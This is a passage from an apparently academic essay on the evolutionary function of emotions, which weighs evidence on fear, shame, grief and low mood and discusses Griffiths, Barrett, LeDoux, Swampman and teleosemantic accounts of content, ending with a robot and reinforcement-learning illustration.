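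The finding about gaze direction suggests that the wide-eyed, gasping face may also have evolved partly to inform others. But in 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea tended to see this face as angry and threatening. That would be surprising if the face had evolved as a signal of fear, but not if it had evolved to help people see.

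### Shame and other people's opinions

Research on shame offers the closest match between an emotion and the circumstance it supposedly indicates. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues think that shame indicates how much an act would lower a person in others' eyes, so that the person can weigh that loss against what the act would gain them. Unlike most theories of this kind, theirs identifies a consumer of this information, the system that decides whether to do something like steal food.

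In a 2016 study in the United States, India and Israel, some participants rated how ashamed they would be if certain embarrassing or discreditable things were true of them. Others rated how badly they would think of someone of whom those things were true. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together. Ratings of sadness and anxiety did not follow the second group's ratings in the same way. In 2018 the same team repeated the exercise with 899 people in 15 small communities around the world, with very different languages and ways of making a living. The average correlation between shame and local disapproval was 0.84.

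Being devalued seems to be enough to cause shame, even in people who have done nothing wrong. In a study by Theresa Robertson, Sznycer and others, people who had contributed generously to a group still felt ashamed if the other members shut them out. This is evidence against the possibility that both groups of raters were only rating how wrong each act was.

These findings are strong evidence that shame tracks devaluation. Sznycer and colleagues also conclude, from the agreement among such remote communities, that selection designed shame to do so, but this doesn't follow. A by-product can track something closely without having been selected to, as tree rings track the years. Children everywhere learn what their neighbours condemn, and if people generally dislike being disliked, their shame would match local opinion in every community without any special system for it. The ratings also concern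 imagined situations, and averaging over many people makes correlations look stronger than they are for individuals.

Better evidence, similar to that on anoles, would show that differences in shame are heritable and that people who feel little or no shame fare worse where they need other people's help. One could also look for a counterpart of SM who can predict exactly what others will think but feels no shame about it. If that person kept doing things that lost them friends, it would suggest that shame influences decisions in a way that prediction alone does not.

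### Is grief for anything?

Grief can disrupt a person's sleep and appetite for months, and it cannot bring the dead back. In *The Nature of Grief* (1999), the psychologist John Archer argues that it is a by-product of attachment. Following John Bowlby, he starts with young children, who protest and search when a parent disappears. This usually works, because most separations are temporary. Adults whose partner dies feel some of the same distress and may find themselves searching too. Selection preserved the bond and the reaction to separation, and grief is their harmful side effect when the separation is permanent.

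On this account, at least part of grief is a selected reaction to separation, which a death triggers even though it can do no good. The long sadness that remains after the searching stops is a better candidate for a by-product.

Nesse has proposed instead that selection shaped grief as a special kind of sadness. It might drive people to look for someone who is missing, warn relatives of whatever caused the death, or take better care of their remaining family. Bo Winegard and colleagues suggested in 2014 that grief signals commitment, since a person who suffers badly over a lost partner is evidently capable of deep attachment and so worth having as an ally. In a later test, people judged those who grieved more to be more loyal and trustworthy. This result does not show that grief was selected as a signal, because by-products can also be informative, as bruises are to doctors.

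Some of the evidence fits both accounts. In 1989 Charles Crawford and colleagues asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of different ages and judge which would cause parents the most grief. The answers correlated with the children's reproductive value, the number of offspring someone of that age can expect to have. The correlation was 0.64 using Canadian figures and 0.92 using figures for the !Kung, a southern African people who then lived by hunting and gathering. Grief therefore seems to indicate the size of a loss. But if parents become more attached to children as their reproductive value rises, grief would increase with it even if grief had no function of its own.

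George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 people from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards. About 46 percent had little depression at any stage, and there was no sign that they had been cold people or had had bad marriages. If people can love someone without a long depression afterwards, selection could apparently have reduced grief and kept attachment, which is a problem for Archer. But those who escaped lightly seemed none the worse for it, which is a problem for Nesse. (Many of them did still have pangs of longing, so little depression does not mean no grief.)

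Szubart (2025), in *What are musical emotions?*, raises the related puzzle of why communities keep playing laments at funerals if sorrow only adds to people's distress. Szubart suggests, without testing the idea, that shared sorrow strengthens bonds and helps people act together after a loss. This would explain why laments survive, but grief itself could still be a by-product that communities have found a use for.

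On present evidence, Archer's account seems more likely, mainly because it requires only attachment and a reaction to separation, both of which selection very probably preserved anyway. Nobody has shown that grieving more benefits anyone.

### Low mood

*Explaining depression* (Nesse, 2009) argues that neuroscience can't fully explain depression without an evolutionary account. A common suggestion is that ordinary low mood helps people stop wasting effort on goals they can't reach. Carsten Wrosch and Gregory Miller (2009) followed 97 teenage girls and found that those with more depressive symptoms became better at letting go of such goals, which predicted fewer symptoms later. Matthew Keller and Nesse (2006) found that symptoms also vary with what went wrong. People cry more after a death or a break-up, and are more tired and pessimistic after a failure.

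This is evidence of fit, and as usual with such evidence, the tiredness and tears might have other explanations. Infections also make people listless and withdrawn, so some features of low mood may be part of the body's defence against disease. It is also unclear whether low mood informs the systems that choose goals or just leaves people with less energy to pursue any, since the girls' results are compatible with both.

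None of this would make severe depression useful. In *Evolutionary psychiatry*, Nesse (2023) calls it a serious mistake to view melancholia or panic disorder as an adaptation, though the capacity for bad feelings is one. In the interview *Why Did Evolution Leave Us Vulnerable to Mental Disorders?*, he adds that people with a disorder often have advantages, but that this doesn't show selection favoured the disorder.

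### The evidence compared

The table rates the evidence that each emotion occurs with its circumstance, that selection preserved it, and that it is a selected indicator.

| | Occurs with its circumstance | Preserved by selection | Preserved for indicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (danger) | Good, despite many false alarms | Strong for wariness in animals; indirect for people | Possible; hardly tested |
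| Fearful face (danger) | Fair; most tests used posed faces | Fair, as an aid to the senses | Weak, and mainly about informing others |
| Shame (being devalued) | Very strong | Plausible; no direct evidence | Plausible; the theory names a consumer, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Grief (death of someone close) | Good, though its intensity varies widely | Good for attachment and separation distress; weak for grief itself | Very weak |
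| Low mood (failing efforts) | Fair | Weak to fair for ordinary low mood; poor for severe depression | Weak |

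## Which part of an emotion was selected

Caution around predators helps female anoles survive, but this is evidence about human fear only if a lizard's caution and a person's fear are the same kind of thing. A frightened person has a fast bodily reaction that may be much like the lizard's, but also has a conscious feeling and thinks of the episode as fear rather than anger or excitement. Selection could have preserved the reaction because it saved lives, without selecting the feeling for any effect of its own. The category "fear" also may not correspond to anything in the brain, in which case selection could not have acted on it.

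### Emotion and jade

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* that emotion is not a natural kind, meaning a category whose members have enough in common that discoveries about some of them reliably hold for the rest. He thinks psychologists have to study different kinds of emotion separately, just as a geologist who wants to know how jade forms has to study jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called "jade", separately. Vitamins aren't a natural kind either. They are a mixed group of chemicals that the human body can't make, or can make only in good conditions, and there is little to discover about how vitamins in general work.

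Griffiths gives three examples of what people call emotions. In the first, someone pokes a man hard in the back as he queues outside a nightclub. He spins round with a threatening expression, his body ready for a fight, and finds that a young woman has tripped and is smiling apologetically. Griffiths calls this kind of reaction an affect program. It is brief, automatic and shared by people in every culture, and it starts before perception is complete. In the second example, someone reflects on years of fault-finding in a failing marriage and feels deep guilt. In the third, a man who has lost his job goes on a killing spree. He may be out of control and yet following a script he learned from films and news reports.

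Only the affect program is a clear candidate for something that selection preserved as a unit. One could still keep emotion as a single category by treating complex emotions as mixtures of basic ones, and Prinz once compared them to cocktails made with shots of basic emotion. Griffiths doubts that this is enough. Jealousy and moral indignation differ in more than their proportions of anger and loss, and guilt can guide a person through hours of negotiation with a spouse and lawyers, long after a basic emotion would have ended. Another philosopher, Louis Charland, thinks neuroscience has found a core process common to all emotions. Griffiths points out that a phobia can set off a basic reaction against the person's considered judgement. This shows that basic reactions can occur without complex emotions, but Charland's view requires only that complex emotions never occur without the core process.

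Griffiths also relies on the difference between homology and analogy. Homologous traits descend from the same ancestral trait, as human and chimpanzee fear probably do. Analogous traits have separate origins and resemble each other because they solve the same problem. Bat and bird wings, for instance, have similar aerodynamic properties but very different internal structures. Fear in a rat and fear in an octopus may be analogous, and Griffiths thinks different kinds of fear within one person are too. If so, we could learn a lot from experiments on rats about how someone reacts to a snake, but very little about how the same person worries over a mortgage.

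However, this argument is about mechanisms, so it doesn't show that complex fears have no function. Bat wings and bird wings are both for flying. Likewise, two kinds of fear could both have the function of indicating danger, although we would need separate evidence for each.

Even a single kind of emotion may have more than one trigger. Griffiths, in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal*, describes a 1994 experiment in which Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms too briefly for them to identify. People with a snake phobia still sweated more at the snakes, and people with a spider phobia at the spiders. They had evaluated the pictures unconsciously. Such low-level evaluations are also unaffected by much of what the person knows, which is why a sterilised cockroach in a drink disgusts even the person who sterilised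 it.

Griffiths thinks that a low-level evaluation is both a belief and an intention, much like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states, and he doubts that it has the sort of content that a thought has. A low-level detector in the man in the queue responded to a hard poke in the back, a cue worth treating as an attack, and prepared his body to respond, though he had not concluded that someone had insulted him. Whatever we call its content, this detector is a better candidate for a selected indicator than the failing spouse's guilt.

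### Barrett's ingredients

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further than Griffiths, who thinks at least the basic emotions are natural kinds. In *Are emotions natural kinds?* (2006), she argued that the evidence was inconsistent with natural boundaries even between emotions such as anger, sadness and fear.

On Barrett's theory, the brain makes emotions from ingredients that it also uses for other purposes. One ingredient is "core affect", a sense of how the body is doing, which can feel pleasant or unpleasant and more or less worked up. Another is past experience, which the brain uses to make sense of this state. The same racing heart can become a symptom of illness, a thrill or an episode of fear, depending on what the person takes to be causing it. Attention helps select which memories the brain uses. Words matter too. Barrett thinks that episodes of anger share no common pattern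 in the body or in behaviour, and that the word "anger" holds them together as a category.

In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager, Barrett and colleagues tested a rival view, which they call locationism. If fear, disgust, anger and sadness each had their own place in the brain, that place should become more active whenever people feel or perceive that emotion, but not other emotions. The researchers looked for such places by combining the results of earlier brain-scanning studies. According to their *Supplementary Materials*, they used 240 comparisons from 91 studies of healthy adults, published between 1993 and 2007. Each comparison set one of five emotions against a neutral condition. In some, people felt the emotion, for instance while looking at pictures or recalling an event. In others, they saw or heard somebody else expressing it.

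The researchers first looked for spots in the brain where one emotion produced activity more consistently than the others did. They then checked whether a larger share of the comparisons for that emotion showed activity there. Finally, they asked which emotions and which experimental methods predicted activity in a region. The popular hypotheses about particular regions did badly:

| Region | Expected emotion | What the combined studies showed |
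|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Fear | More consistent activity when people perceived fear in others, but other emotions were about as likely to activate the same spots; feeling disgust activated it more consistently than feeling fear did |
| Anterior insula | Disgust | Perceiving disgust on the right side; feeling anger on the left |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Anger | Mainly disgust, though one analysis linked the left side to feeling anger |
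| Anterior cingulate cortex | Sadness | No special connection with sadness |

Every region that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. Many of the regions also take part in memory, language and attention, as Barrett's theory predicts.

### Networks instead of places

This is strong evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region, but few theorists rely on that idea. Klaus Scherer, who explains emotions by appraisals, complained in a commentary on Lindquist and colleagues that they had misrepresented most of their rivals, and said his own theory fitted the results equally well. Gopikrishna Deshpande and three colleagues added that the data showed only that regions were active in the same studies, not that they worked together.

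Scarantino's commentary made the most important point for defenders of distinct emotions. A region can do different jobs in different networks. Broca's area, for example, is important for language but also helps prepare movements. Fear might therefore have its own network even if every part of that network also belongs to others. Lindquist and colleagues had said that such widely distributed networks would support their view. Scarantino disagreed, because on their theory fear has nothing distinctive for such a network to produce.

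A few years later, a team that included Barrett found something like these distinctive patterns. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) used 148 studies with 2,159 participants to train a statistical model to identify which of five emotions a study was about, using only the locations of peak brain activity. They tested the model on studies left out of its training. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It did best on fear, at 86 percent, and worst on anger, at 43 percent.

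Part of this success might have come from differences in how researchers induce each emotion. Ninety percent of the fear studies used visual images, but only half of the sadness studies did. When Wager and colleagues controlled for this, accuracy fell only to 61 percent. The patterns involved many brain systems, including ones for perception and memory, and they concluded that their findings were incompatible with brain systems dedicated to particular emotions.

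That conclusion seems too strong. The patterns rule out a self-contained fear region, but Scarantino had proposed a distributed network for fear. However, the patterns don't show that anyone inherited such a network. Most participants were of European descent, and people who learned similar ideas about fear might construct it in similar ways. The dispute has continued, and *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett co-authored, reported a neural basis common to different emotions.

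Electrical stimulation gives better evidence of what a region does, because the experimenter causes the activity. Fausto Caruana and colleagues reported in 2011 that stimulating the front of the insula in macaques made them grimace in disgust and refuse food. Stimulating a part further back made them smack their lips, a friendly gesture in macaques. Lindquist and colleagues already accept that particular behaviours have their own circuits, but deny that a behaviour is an emotion. A rat facing a threat may freeze, flee or kick bedding at it, using different circuits each time, so they ask which of these circuits would be the fear network. One possible answer is that the circuits belong to a larger system that determines which one is used when there is danger, but stimulating the insula doesn't show whether such a system exists.

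Neither side can establish from its scans which part of an emotion selection preserved. Fever is very probably a selected response, yet no organ is specific to it. The body produces a fever by shivering and narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, the same responses it uses to keep warm on a cold day. Conversely, literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds reliably to written words, although writing is far too recent for selection to have produced a patch for reading.

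### What could have been selected if Barrett is right

Even if humans constructed the category "fear", much of what goes into an episode of fear could have been selected. Lindquist and colleagues accept that mammals have circuits for freezing, startling, attacking and caring for their young. Each of these responses could have been selected. The anole experiment would still show that caution on the ground helps where there are predators, because it measured a behaviour and not an emotion.

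Core affect may be a selected indicator. Lindquist and colleagues call changes in it a "homeostatic barometer" that reflects whether things around the animal are good or bad for it. If other systems evolved to use this information, core affect would have the function of indicating how things are going, but not danger or loss in particular. On this view, a person who felt bad when all was well would be mistaken, but nothing in the inherited part of the state would make the mistake about danger rather than about an insult.

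Selection could also have preserved the ability to sort situations into useful categories. In their commentary, Paul Smaldino and Jeffrey Schank find it more plausible that evolution produced one flexible system for generating emotions than a separate system for each. They offer this as a general expectation about complex systems, not as evidence about emotion. If they are right, Millikan's idea of derived functions would allow newly learned emotions to have functions too. Someone who has learned to group growling dogs, cliffs and unpaid bills together as dangers might then have fears whose function is to indicate danger, even if people don't inherit fear itself. Those fears could be mistaken, and their content would depend on what the person had learned.

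Kurth argues in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?* that theories like Barrett's give felt experience and everyday concepts too large a role, and so are wrong about which states are emotions and what emotions do. Scherer raised the related problem that babies and most animals may not have emotions if having one requires categorising one's state. Barrett can reply that babies and animals have core affect and defensive reactions, and that it matters little whether we call these emotions. That reply seems fair as far as selection is concerned.

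### LeDoux's second thoughts about fear

In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described two routes by which information about a threat reaches the amygdala. A fast, crude one runs directly from the thalamus, an early relay for the senses, and a slower one passes through the cortex. Many philosophers thought he had found where fear comes from, and Griffiths cited his work as support for affect programs.

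LeDoux now thinks "it was a mistake to use the expression 'fear system'". Majeed explains in *The New LeDoux* that LeDoux objects to the expression because most people take "fear" to mean a conscious feeling. The circuits LeDoux studied detect threats and organise defensive responses, and he thinks other circuits, in the cortex, produce the feeling. He prefers to call the defensive circuits "survival circuits" and to keep "fear" for the feeling.

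Majeed lists five findings that LeDoux thinks this separation explains:

- How frightened people feel does not correspond closely to how their bodies and behaviour respond.
- People with damage to the amygdala lack normal defensive responses but can still feel fear, as SM did when she breathed carbon dioxide.
- Threats that people don't consciously notice can activate the amygdala and the body's defences without any feeling of fear.
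- No single circuit below the cortex accounts for the feeling.
- Drugs that researchers chose for their effects on frightened animals tend to change people's behaviour more than their feelings.

These findings make it unsafe to treat a racing heart or a rat's freezing as a measure of felt fear, but they are weaker evidence that the feeling has a separate source. An infection causes both fever and aches, yet the patients with the highest fevers don't always ache the most. Similarly, a single process could produce both the feeling and the defensive response, with other factors affecting each.

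The neuroscientists Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington defended a view of this kind in 2018. They think that one system evolved to deal with danger, and that it produces what people say they feel as well as behaviour and bodily changes. In another commentary on Lindquist and colleagues, Beatrice de Gelder and Mathieu Vandenbulcke mention patients whose epilepsy comes from scarring in the amygdala. Some of them feel intense fear during seizures, with nothing to be afraid of. A seizure can spread well beyond where it starts, so these cases don't prove that the amygdala produces the feeling by itself. They do suggest that it can contribute, which LeDoux accepts, though SM's panic shows that the feeling doesn't always require the amygdala.

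If LeDoux is right, nearly all the experimental evidence that selection preserved fear concerns the defensive circuits. Majeed thinks this could be devastating for theories that relied on LeDoux's earlier work. Griffiths could perhaps partly defend his theory by saying that an affect program need not include a feeling. Prinz would still have to explain what, if anything, the feeling of fear adds to a racing heart.

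### The steam whistle

The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1874 that the brain causes conscious states but that these states have no effects, a view philosophers call epiphenomenalism. He compared consciousness to a steam locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. On this view, the feeling of fear would be a by-product, like the sound of a beating heart.

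Huxley's evidence came from purposeful behaviour that seemed to go on without consciousness. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain still keeps its balance on a slowly turning hand. A French sergeant with a head wound had spells in which he walked about, ate and smoked but did not react to pinpricks. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious during these spells. Even if he was, his case would show only that people can do some things without consciousness, not that consciousness does nothing in people who have it.

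William James replied with an argument from evolution, which he set out most fully in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings influence behaviour, natural selection can explain this pattern, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water and die within minutes. But if feelings have no influence, an animal could find burning delightful and breathing agonising and still behave as sensibly as any other, so it would be a coincidence that beneficial things tend to feel pleasant and harmful things unpleasant.

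The match has exceptions. Drunkenness can be pleasant, for example, and lead salts taste sweet. James knew there were many exceptions, but thought they concerned experiences that were not vital or not universal. This seems roughly right, and it helps his case. The match is best for things like suffocation and injury, which have threatened animals for as long as there have been animals.

Huxley's defenders can say that selection explains the match even if feelings have no effects. Animals survived because fire put their brains into a state that made them retreat, and this state also happens to hurt. In the same way, the heart's thump reliably accompanies pumping, though the thump itself wasn't selected. This would explain why burns always feel the same, but not why they feel bad. Physics explains why a pumping heart makes a noise, but Huxley's defenders have no comparable explanation of why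 a state that causes retreat should hurt rather than feel pleasant. They have to assume a remarkably convenient law of nature that joins the two.

James has a smaller version of the same problem. If agony attracted animals to things and delight drove them away, selection would have favoured animals that felt agony when they ate and delight when they were burned. To explain why eating feels good and burns hurt, James has to assume that pleasant feelings attract and unpleasant ones repel. If this is just another law of nature, it is a convenient one too. His argument is much stronger if repelling us is part of what makes a feeling unpleasant, because then there is no further fact to explain.

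Many philosophers would avoid the choice between Huxley and James by saying that a feeling is identical to a brain state. If pain is the brain state that makes an animal retreat, then pain makes the animal retreat, and selection for that state was selection for pain. This is a good answer to Huxley, but it explains the match only if the state counts as pain partly because of what it does. If the state were pain because of the chemistry of certain cells instead, selection could have connected the cells for delight to the muscles for retreat, and animals would have survived just as well.

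A weaker view is that brain states *fix* feelings without being identical to them, so that two people with exactly the same brain states must feel the same. If so, no one could have a normal person's brain states and enjoy being burned. Yet the feeling might still have no effects, just as a shadow is fixed by an object and the light but moves neither. Someone who holds this view has to say whether the feeling causes anything or only accompanies the brain state that does.

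Another, simpler reason to doubt Huxley is that people talk about their feelings, and LeDoux treats such reports as the main evidence for conscious states. If feelings have no effects, nobody has ever said "I'm frightened" because of how fear feels. That is possible but hard to believe, and it would leave Huxley with little reason to trust anyone's reports about consciousness, including his own.

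It is therefore reasonable to think that feelings do something, but this is not enough to make the feeling of fear a selected indicator. A pain that simply drives an animal back from a fire, for example, would be a selected response rather than an indicator. James's argument also concerns only whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. It does not explain why danger feels like fear and rotten food like disgust, when both could have felt bad in the same way.

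### Why disgust feels like that

In *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024), Brian Ballard accepts for the sake of argument that disgust represents things as foul. On Prinz's early theory, the link between the feeling of disgust and foulness is as arbitrary as that between a radar detector's beep and police radar, since the manufacturer could have chosen any other noise. Ballard thinks the link is not arbitrary, because the feeling of disgust suits foulness.

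One explanation is that disgust includes an urge to get away, which is the right response to a pile of sludge. Ballard tests this explanation with his creature whose admiration of mountains feels like our disgust. The creature wants to do everything an admirer of mountains should do, yet its feeling still seems wrong for admiring mountains. If so, an inappropriate urge can't be the reason.

The obvious reply is that there couldn't be such a creature, because revulsion without any urge to get away would not be revulsion. Ballard has five answers:

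1. The brain circuits that move us to act are separate from those that make us conscious of an emotion, and they often act first.
2. Readers pity Anna Karenina without being moved to help her.
3. Regret and fond remembrance both make people dwell on the past, though one is unpleasant and the other pleasant.
4. Regret and shame are both unpleasant, but regret makes people dwell on what happened and shame makes them avoid thinking about it.
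5. A chain smoker can feel compelled to light a fiftieth cigarette that he expects not to enjoy.

None of these arguments is decisive. Ballard bases the first on LeDoux's work, but even if one circuit moves us before we feel anything, the later feeling could contain an urge of its own. Readers know they can't help Anna, but many still wish someone would. Regret makes people want to avoid repeating what they did, as Ballard allows when he compares it with shame, and fond memories make people want to repeat what they remember. Regret and shame show that unpleasantness doesn't determine exactly what a person wants to do, but Ballard's opponents need only say that unpleasantness always involves wanting *something* to stop. The smoker may be repelled by the cigarette and drawn to it at the same time.

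Some medical evidence also favours his opponents. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain, but they don't mind it and make little effort to avoid it. They seem to have lost the unpleasantness and the urge together, as one would expect if the two were the same thing.

Anyone who finds James convincing faces a further difficulty. If revulsion normally drives people away from things, then something in the inverted creature must prevent it from doing so. If revulsion never drives anyone away, it is a by-product, like a steam whistle, and selection could not have kept it from becoming attached to mountains. Ballard says that even if the creature were impossible, the case would be instructive because we can imagine it well enough to notice the mismatch. But what we notice could then be the missing urge to move away, which was the explanation he wanted to rule out.

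His best cases keep the unpleasantness the same. In one, a creature feels danger the way we feel humiliation, and in another, it feels foulness the way we feel rage. These pairings also seem wrong, and a general link between feeling bad and being bad can't explain why. But the urges differ, since humiliation makes people want to hide and rage makes them want to attack. Habit may also make the pairings seem wrong. Experienced drivers would find a green light for "stop" jarring, and a creature that had always felt humiliated by tigers might find nothing odd about it.

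Ballard's own suggestion is that feelings resemble values as maps resemble places. Emotions would then be icons, representations that share features with what they represent. He offers this as a repair to Prinz's early theory. He thinks that without something like it, the view that emotions are perceptions of value can't explain why feelings suit the values they represent.

Ballard can't yet say what the resemblance is or how the mind would use it. The first gap is more serious. Foul things are bad for us largely because they can make us ill, and the likelihood of causing illness doesn't seem to have any feature that a feeling could resemble. The urge to spit something out is a suitable response to that danger, but it doesn't resemble it.

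## Beings without an evolutionary past

The case for treating fear as an indicator rests on what fear did for our ancestors, or at least on what a person has learned. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone with neither ancestors nor a past. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact duplicate of Davidson, whom he called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and continues Davidson's work, and nobody can tell the difference.

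Suppose that Swampman meets a snake. His heart races, his eyes widen and he runs. On an etiological theory, his fear has no function, because neither selection nor learning produced it. If content depends on functions of that kind, his fear does not represent danger, and he makes no mistake even if the snake is rubber. Yet his fear differs from Davidson's only in its history. It would occur with danger as reliably as Davidson's, and other parts of him would use it as a guide to whatever extent Davidson's did.

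On the etiological theory, Swampman's organs have no functions either. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as a chance duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest in the same way. The theory implies that only Lalor has something wrong with him, because the lump in the duplicate's chest isn't for pumping blood. One could accept this about hearts and still find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts about anything.

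A theory of function that leaves out history would avoid the problem. Bence Nanay, for example, proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman has functions as soon as he exists. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that almost anything an animal does would help it in some circumstances, so theories of this kind imply far too many functions. He adds that a future benefit can't explain why the animal behaves as it does now.

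### Living with the verdict

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs or fears about anything, and think our intuition that he does is wrong. They compare imagining Swampman with beliefs to imagining water without H2O, which people in 1700 could seem to do although no such thing was possible. Neander also explains why the intuition is so strong. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye has come from selection or design, so we have learned to infer a thing's function from how it looks, but this inference fails for Swampman.

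Millikan also argues that human beings are a historical kind, united by descent, so we can't infer anything about Swampman from what we know about humans. Shea points out that this can't be right in general, because Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would. Millikan therefore has to explain why content, unlike weight, depends on ancestry.

The philosopher David Papineau offers his theory as an account of what beliefs are in the actual world, where every creature that has them also has a history, so an imaginary Swampman with beliefs does not refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte objects that one cannot admit even the possibility of such a Swampman and still reduce content to history. Papineau's reply also works only while Swampmen are imaginary. He concedes that if there were many such creatures, our ways of explaining behaviour would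 depend on something other than history. Some machines may be similar enough to Swampmen to count.

Dretske imagined a duplicate of his Toyota Tercel that came into existence by chance, with a needle on the dashboard that did not move with the fuel level. Nobody put the needle there to measure fuel, so it has not failed at anything and is not a broken fuel gauge. This seems right about the car, and it is the best reason for thinking that an exact copy of an indicator need not be an indicator.

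### How soon a history can begin

The strictest etiological theories imply that Swampman could live for fifty years and still have no thoughts. According to Lalor, Neander holds that Swampman could at best go through a "replica" of learning and acquire replica beliefs, because he has no evolutionary history.

Shea's account is much less restrictive. He calls an effect a stabilised function of a system if producing it has systematically helped in one of three ways: through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the individual organism alive. The last two depend only on the individual's own recent past. For a system's inner states to have content, he also requires that the system can produce the effect from a range of starting points and in varied conditions.

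To argue that history matters, he imagines two machines that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to the side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. At first, nothing makes catching a success and glancing a failure. If a random event alters Catcher so that it behaves like Misser, we can't say whether it has started to fail or to succeed at something else. But if Catcher has already been catching things and adjusting its reach in response to feedback, the alteration is damage, and we can explain its misses by saying that it misrepresents where the objects are.

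On this account, Swampman's first flight from a snake is neither right nor wrong, but his fear could soon acquire a function. How soon depends on what happens to him. In the worked example of false alarms, only 4.6 percent of an animal's fears were correct. At that rate, Swampman would need about 22 frights, on average, before running saved him from a real danger, and until then fear would have done nothing for his survival. Learning could give his fear a function sooner, since he would feel relieved each time he got away. But relief also keeps people avoiding harmless lifts, so a function that came from relief alone might have little to do with danger.

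Lalor thinks that content can arise within a single act. Swampman starts waving his hand the way Lalor does to shoo a fly. Swampman will go on waving only if a fly is there, and Lalor claims that once he does, the states controlling his hand are about the fly. This conclusion seems premature, because the fly explains why the hand keeps moving, but for the movement to have a function, its *effects* would have to explain why it continues.

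Shea restricts his account to fairly simple, unconscious processes. He leaves open whether a human Swampman might have contentful thoughts from the start, because such a being would be conscious and have a much more sophisticated mind.

### Could Swampman suffer?

Many philosophers find it plausible that what people feel at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their bodies and brains. If so, Swampman feels pain when he burns his hand, even in his first minute. It is then awkward to say that none of his states has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sensation of red. If Swampman has one, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this appears to be a state with content. Similarly, the burn presumably makes it seem to him that something is wrong with his hand.

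Dretske avoids the conflict by denying that feelings depend only on a person's present physical state, so he can say that Swampman feels nothing. Neander and Papineau deny instead that a conscious feeling has to represent anything. On their view, Swampman could be terrified of a rubber snake without being mistaken about it.

Even people willing to deny that Swampman's mental states have content often hesitate to deny that he feels pain. Content could depend on the past, but pain seems to depend on what is happening to him now. Similarly, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it would hurt just as much if a lamp had caused it. Wrongly denying his pain is also more serious than wrongly denying that his fear is about danger, because it might lead someone to operate on him without an anaesthetic.

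This hesitation doesn't apply to machines. The reason to think Swampman feels pain is that he is physically identical to someone who does, and no robot is. But a robot's lack of an evolutionary past is no reason to deny that it feels pain, unless something like Dretske's view is correct.

### A robot that runs hot

Most machines are unlike Swampman in another way, because they have a past that explains why their parts are there. Consider a warehouse robot that does heavy computing as it works:

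- Its main chip warms up under load. The warmth is a natural sign of how hard the chip is working, but the chip isn't there to produce it, so it is a by-product.
- When the chip gets hot, a switch starts a fan. The fan cools the chip directly, as a closing eyelid protects the eye, so its starting is a response. (The switch's signal to the fan might be an indicator, like the signal that triggers a blink.)
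- A sensor sends a temperature reading to the program that plans the robot's day. When the reading is high, the program puts off demanding jobs. The reading helps only by guiding the planner, so it is an indicator, provided it has the right kind of history.

Suppose an engineer connected the sensor to the planner to prevent overheating. The reading then has a function the way a smoke alarm does. If the sensor sticks at 40 °C while the chip reaches 95 °C, the reading is false.

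Shea recognises functions that come from design, but he sets them aside when he explains where content comes from in the first place, because they depend on the designer's intentions. Designed functions also need not serve the machine's own good. He mentions a robot that could be built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. One of the robot's states could have the function of indicating that the power source was close, but not because getting there was good for the robot. If fear represents danger *to the one who feels it*, a designed function to indicate something isn't enough for fear, because it must also be possible for things to go badly for the machine.

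The engineer's own purposes may come from evolution. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online forum post, describes a chain in which a training procedure optimised a language model, a human optimised the procedure, and evolution optimised the human. The post does not require every such chain to end in evolution. That seems right if learning can create functions by itself, as Shea and Garson believe.

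### Copies and rewards

Engineers can also get a temperature-guided planner without designing one. They might generate a thousand random variants of a planning program, test each in a simulated warehouse, copy the best with small changes and repeat. If the temperature reading happens to affect which jobs the robot takes in one variant, and robots running it overheat less and finish more jobs, that variant's descendants will spread. This is selection in the ordinary sense, with variation, inheritance and competition. The engineers chose how to score the programs, much as Belyaev chose to breed from the tamest foxes, but they may never find out that the winning program uses temperature.

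Reinforcement learning changes a single system through rewards. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one common method, in which the system estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each action it corrects its estimate by some fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the robot's old estimate for the action it took, R is the reward it received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in its new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot estimates that taking a heavy job when the chip is hot is worth 5. It takes the job and receives a reward of 1, but is now close to shutting down, where even the best action is worth −20. With γ at 0.9, the robot changes its estimate by a fraction of −22 (1 − 18 − 5). The estimate falls, and in time the robot rests when the temperature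 reading is high.

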